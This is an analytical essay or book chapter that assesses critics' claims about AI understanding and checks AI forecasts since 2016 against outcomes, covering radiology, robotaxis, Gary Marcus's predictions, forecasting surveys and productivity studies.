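Only some critics make a version of the no-understanding claim that an experiment could refute:

| Critic | What understanding requires | What could count against the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | The physical powers of a brain, or something equivalent | No behavior by any program |
| Salvaggio | An inner state that makes discernment possible | No behavior |
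| Bender and Koller | Recovering a speaker's intent, which text alone can't teach | A text-only model that passed every sensitive test |
| Mancoridis and colleagues | Applying a concept correctly, not just defining it | Few errors in use after a correct definition |
| Mitchell | Doing the right thing reliably in new situations | Reliable success in such situations |

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, thinks the first two rows matter less than they seem to. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), he argues that what intelligence "really is" is less important than whether people take a model to be intelligent. He distinguishes credulous judges, who have friendly chats with a model and accept its answers, from incredulous ones, who probe it for weaknesses. Someone who reads the AI summary above a list of search results and looks no further is a credulous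 judge, perhaps without noticing.

In 1950 Turing compared his imitation game to an oral examination, which he thought could reveal whether someone really understood a subject or had learned it "parrot fashion". An examiner who hears a good definition asks for an example next. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested got 40 percent of such examples wrong after defining the concept correctly, so a judge who asked only for the definition would have missed these failures.

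## How forecasts by critics and promoters since 2016 have turned out

Simon and Newell's 1957 forecasts were easy to check because they had a deadline. AI's promoters have kept giving deadlines since 2016 and have missed many of them. Critics have mostly described what machines can't do without saying when that might change, so their claims are harder to check.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

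In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose laboratory built AlexNet, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that neural networks would read scans better than people within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later the United States had about 10 percent more active radiologists, and they earned $571,000 on average, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

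The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that programs would take over reading images, a subject he knew well. His advice also depended on what else radiologists do and who pays them, which he knew much less about. Even the prediction came only partly true. Most of the programs look for one condition in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes newer programs that measure tumors, move urgent scans to the front of the queue and sometimes draft an interpretation.

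Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes Hinton, who now calls his forecast "way early". He says that cheaper reading led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked people and only read images. Reading takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. Suppose a radiologist works nine hours a day, three of them on reading, and a program halves the reading time. The same work now takes 7.5 hours, so a hospital could manage with 17 percent fewer radiologists. If the number of scans then rises by 25 percent and the other work rises in proportion, the total is 7.5 × 1.25, or about 9.4 hours, and the hospital needs more radiologists than before.

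Radiologists' caseloads rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, though an aging population and wider insurance coverage account for some of that. Medicare and Medicaid also protect radiologists' jobs by paying for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The number of radiologists is therefore poor evidence of how well AI reads scans. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) compares Hinton's forecast with a shortage of about 600 imaging technologists around San Francisco, but technologists operate the scanners, and a program that interprets images would not replace them. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, according to Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities?* (2026), but he no longer seems to give a date.

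As with chess, the forecasts for driverless cars were wrong, but the machines arrived later. In 2016 Ford promised driverless cars for ride-hailing services by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Argo AI, the company Ford was relying on, closed in 2022. Tesla began a small taxi service in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in every car. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week.

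Speech recognition also took longer than forecast. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that Bill Gates predicted it would become mainstream in 2002, then 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Pieraccini, who worked in the field and admits to making such promises himself, writes that meeting them took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

### Marcus's ten limits

Gary Marcus, who mocked the Loebner Prize programs in 2013, probably has the longest record of dated statements of any critic. His *Deep Learning* (2018) listed ten limits of the neural networks of the time and suggested that the approach might be nearing a wall. Most of the limits begin with "thus far", so he was describing the present, as Dreyfus said he had been doing in 1965. The third column is a judgment, and Marcus would dispute several entries.

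| Limit | His example | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs huge amounts of data | People learn what a "schmister" is (a sister aged between 10 and 21) from one definition | Models can use a new word from a definition, but training them still takes vast amounts of text |
| Transfers poorly | A game program failed when researchers moved the paddle | Much improved, but still unreliable |
| Has no natural way to handle nested structure | A clause inside a clause | Largely overcome in practice |
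| Struggles with inferences that go beyond the text | "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" | Largely overcome for simple cases |
| Is not transparent | Billions of unlabeled weights | Remains |
| Doesn't combine well with existing knowledge | Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt? | Chatbots answer such questions easily |
| Can't inherently tell causes from correlations | Children's height and vocabulary grow together | Models can explain the example; whether they reason causally is disputed |
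| Assumes a stable world | Google's flu forecasts missed the peak of 2013 | Remains, though models can now search the web |
| Can't be fully trusted | A network took a plastic turtle for a rifle | Remains |
| Is hard to engineer with | Nobody can guarantee results on new data | Remains |

Marcus thought that many of these problems had the same source, and he illustrated it with an experiment from 1997. Using only even numbers, he trained small networks to return whatever number they received, so that f(12) = 12. The numbers were in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. The networks failed on odd numbers, answering 14 for 15, for example.

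The failure follows from the training rule, which changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last input was always 0 during training and its weights never changed. The correct last output was also always 0, so the network learned to output 0 there whatever the input. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, it answered 1110, which is 14.

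Marcus concluded that networks can fill in gaps between their training examples but can't go beyond them. Developers have since dealt with this largely by training on so much data that few questions fall outside it. In doing so they effectively conceded his diagnosis, but the approach worked far better than he expected. In 2018 he wrote that, as far as he could tell, deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions such as whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin.

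He also warned that if driverless cars disappointed people, the whole field could suffer a sharp fall in popularity and funding. The cars fell short of what was promised, but investment in AI grew enormously.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Marcus made the argument again in March 2022, in the Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. OpenAI had found that language models improved predictably with more data and computing power, and many people expected this scaling to lead to general intelligence. Marcus replied that the findings measured word prediction, not comprehension. He cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and thought that scaling might "already" be approaching diminishing returns. He wanted hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs, and pointed to a 2021 contest at NetHack, a dungeon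 game with a new maze every time, in which a symbolic program beat the best neural one by about three to one.

OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 a year later. Marcus graded his own article in March 2024, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" but judged the article "right on the money", because it had been about obstacles to general intelligence. He marked most of its statements "still true". Many of them are claims that models make stupid errors or invent facts, which would stay true even if the errors became a hundred times rarer. He was wrong that driverless cars still had no commercial rollout, as Waymo was already charging passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco.

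The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling* that OpenAI's later models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus agreed that the models had become more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. Both could be right, but if errors keep getting rarer, the underlying problem will matter less and less to users.

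Marcus's short-term forecasts have done better. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, expected no artificial general intelligence (AGI) that year. A year later, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. He graded them himself, and some were safe. Someone who had predicted every year since 1956 that AGI would not arrive that year would have a nearly perfect record. The comparison with Musk is still fair, because both were forecasting 2025.

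### The horse riding an astronaut

A dispute in the summer of 2022 concerned whether such failures show a missing ability. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which drew pictures from written descriptions, drew an astronaut riding a horse when asked for a horse riding an astronaut. Marcus took this as a sign that it did not understand how the words fitted together. He had also told *New Scientist* that the new models were "like parlour tricks".

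The neuroscientist Erik Hoel answered him in *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He showed that DALL-E 2 drew the scene correctly when asked for a horse riding on the shoulders of an astronaut. He argued that critics were making a category error by judging a model on one bad answer, as they might judge a person. People try to get an answer right the first time, but a model can produce ten attempts in seconds, so one failure shows little about its ability.

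The success with the longer wording proves that the program could draw the scene, but not that it understood the first request. An example with invented numbers shows how it could have used the word order but given it too little weight. Suppose that its training made an astronaut on a horse 1,000 times as likely as a horse on an astronaut, and that the word order of the first request favored the horse on top by 50 to 1. The usual picture would still win by 20 to 1. If the longer wording favored the unusual picture by 10,000 to 1, that picture would win by 10 to 1.

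People sometimes make the same kind of mistake. One reader of The Intrinsic Perspective admitted misreading the request as an astronaut riding a horse. Another mentioned the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, which many people answer with "two" although the ark was Noah's. But people can usually see the mistake when they look again, whereas DALL-E 2 did not recheck the request.

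Hoel's point about repeated attempts is sound for pictures. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. But someone or something still has to pick out the successful attempt. A person can do this at a glance for a picture, and Lean can do it for a formal proof, but a passenger in a driverless car can't choose the best of ten attempts at a junction.

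Marcus replied that he was not holding machines to a human standard. He distinguished whether a model does its job from whether it is a good model of people, and noted that a good calculator is a bad model of human arithmetic. He also denied changing his criteria. In 2012 he had written that neural networks lacked ways to represent causes, make logical inferences and use knowledge of what objects are for, and ten years later he thought this was still true. Hoel thought the newest models had overcome all of these limits because they could sometimes do such things. Marcus had kept the same criteria, but neither man had said how often a system must succeed to meet them.

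In 2022 Alexander bet that within three years an image program would be able to draw at least three of five complicated scenes, such as a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut, with ten attempts at each. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five. The failures of 2022 were therefore limits of the programs of the time and not of neural networks in general. But they were not purely a matter of size, because GPT-4o used a different method, built into a language model. Marcus had said that scaling alone would not be enough.

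### Marcus in 2026

Marcus now argues that the companies have adopted his proposal without admitting it. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) summarizes an interview from November in which he says that since late 2023 developers have surrounded their models with ordinary programming, called the harness. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, which had more than 500,000 lines. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4 percent of it was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request, the program carries it out, and the model outputs another.

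Marcus is right that such systems are hybrids and that the harness matters, since it accounted for the difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. But results on the same benchmark suggest that the models contributed more, because newer models raised the best comparable score by more than the change of harness did. Counting lines of code can't show where the ability comes from. Infobae also points out that the harness, unlike an expert system's rules, only manages permissions, tools and memory and leaves the knowledge to the model. The combination Marcus recommended has therefore arrived, but its symbolic part has a more limited role than symbolic AI researchers had intended.

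His main complaint has moved toward money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published in November, Marcus (2026) recalls his 2023 warnings that companies using similar methods would end up in a price war with little profit. He grants there is an argument that reliability is improving, but doubts it will improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. This business forecast could come true even if the models kept getting better, as it did for many makers of expert systems.

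| Forecast | Due | Outcome by late 2026 | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: neural networks will read scans better than radiologists | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Missed for the whole range of scans | Whether AI will eventually read nearly all of them |
| Ford, 2016: driverless cars for ride-hailing | 2021 | Missed | Nothing |
| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed | When Tesla will get there, if ever |
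| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Missed | Which abilities should count |
| Marcus, 2018 and 2022: deep learning may be near a wall | No date | Models improved greatly | How much of the gain came from scale |
| Marcus, for 2025: no AGI that year | End of 2025 | Correct on most definitions | Whether the definition was fair |
| Marcus, for 2026: no AGI in 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Open, though the head of the chip company Nvidia says AGI has arrived | What AGI means |
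| Marcus, for 2026: people will remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble | No date | Too early to say | Whether there is a bubble |

### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Individuals such as Musk have usually expected too much too soon, while groups of forecasters have more often expected too little. The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when there will be an even chance that machines outperform people at every task. In 2016 the answer was about 2061, in 2022 it was 2060, and in late 2023, after ChatGPT, 2,778 researchers said 2047. The same researchers gave 2116 for machines that could do every human occupation. The two questions are nearly the same, but the answers differ by 69 years, so neither date is very reliable.

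In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that if AGI arrives before 2100, its median expert expects it in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, a system must do better than 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

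In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, put the first general AI system decades away. By July 2026, the median date was October 2032. The forecast for "weakly general" AI moved later instead. In 2023 it was around 2026, and by July 2026 it was August 2028. That question requires a single system to pass several tests, including Winograd schemas and an old video game, so the date depends partly on when somebody runs the tests. Metaculus forecasters first expected too little progress and then, at least on this question, too much.

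### Does it produce anything useful?

Another reader of The Intrinsic Perspective defended the phrase "parlor tricks" in 2022, arguing that GPT-3 had been available for years with no major application. A programmer in the same discussion replied that an AI assistant saved him "massive amounts of time". Researchers have since measured both what the systems can do and what people produce with them.

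METR, an American organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in the spring of 2026, METR gave at least 16 hours.

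METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in March 2026 it corrected a modeling choice that had raised recent values by up to 20 percent or so. A success rate of one half is also a low standard for most jobs. A simplified version of the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon. If h is 16 hours, the model succeeds on 80 percent of four-hour tasks but reaches 95 percent only on tasks of about 50 minutes. The steep rise in METR's chart is thus compatible with Marcus's complaint that the systems are unreliable. It is hard to reconcile with a wall in 2022.

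People's output has grown more slowly. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time, though they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Hao He and colleagues compared open-source projects that adopted the AI programming tool Cursor with similar projects that didn't. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but the increase faded, while their code stayed more complicated and set off more warnings from automatic checks.

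Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised programmers' activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Releases could rise much less than activity even if the extra code was useful, because writing code is only part of the work on a release. If it takes a third of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the total work falls to 2/3 + 1/(3 × 2.8) = 0.79 of what it was, and programmers can release about 27 percent more. The lack of a corresponding rise in downloads is stronger evidence for the critics, because it suggests that people did not want much of the extra software.

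Evidence from outside programming is weaker still. Newport reports in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that the agents that companies had promised for other office work fell far short, and that one spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a menu on a real estate website. In November 2026 Marcus cited a Bank of England study of about 10,000 decision-makers that found limited productivity gains so far, according to Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become 'WeWork Of AI'*. He has also noted that the harm to jobs he feared has been "more modest than some people expected" (Marcus (2026), in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*). Both observations are consistent with tools that can do parts of many jobs but few entire jobs.

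Mathematics is the clearest case of AI systems producing finished work. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, including claimed advances on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and on a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Many came with proofs in Lean, which leaves little room for logical error, though people still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem the manuscript claims. OpenAI warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that the results without such proofs could contain mistakes. The number of manuscripts measures activity, and mathematicians will take longer to find out how many of the theorems they need.
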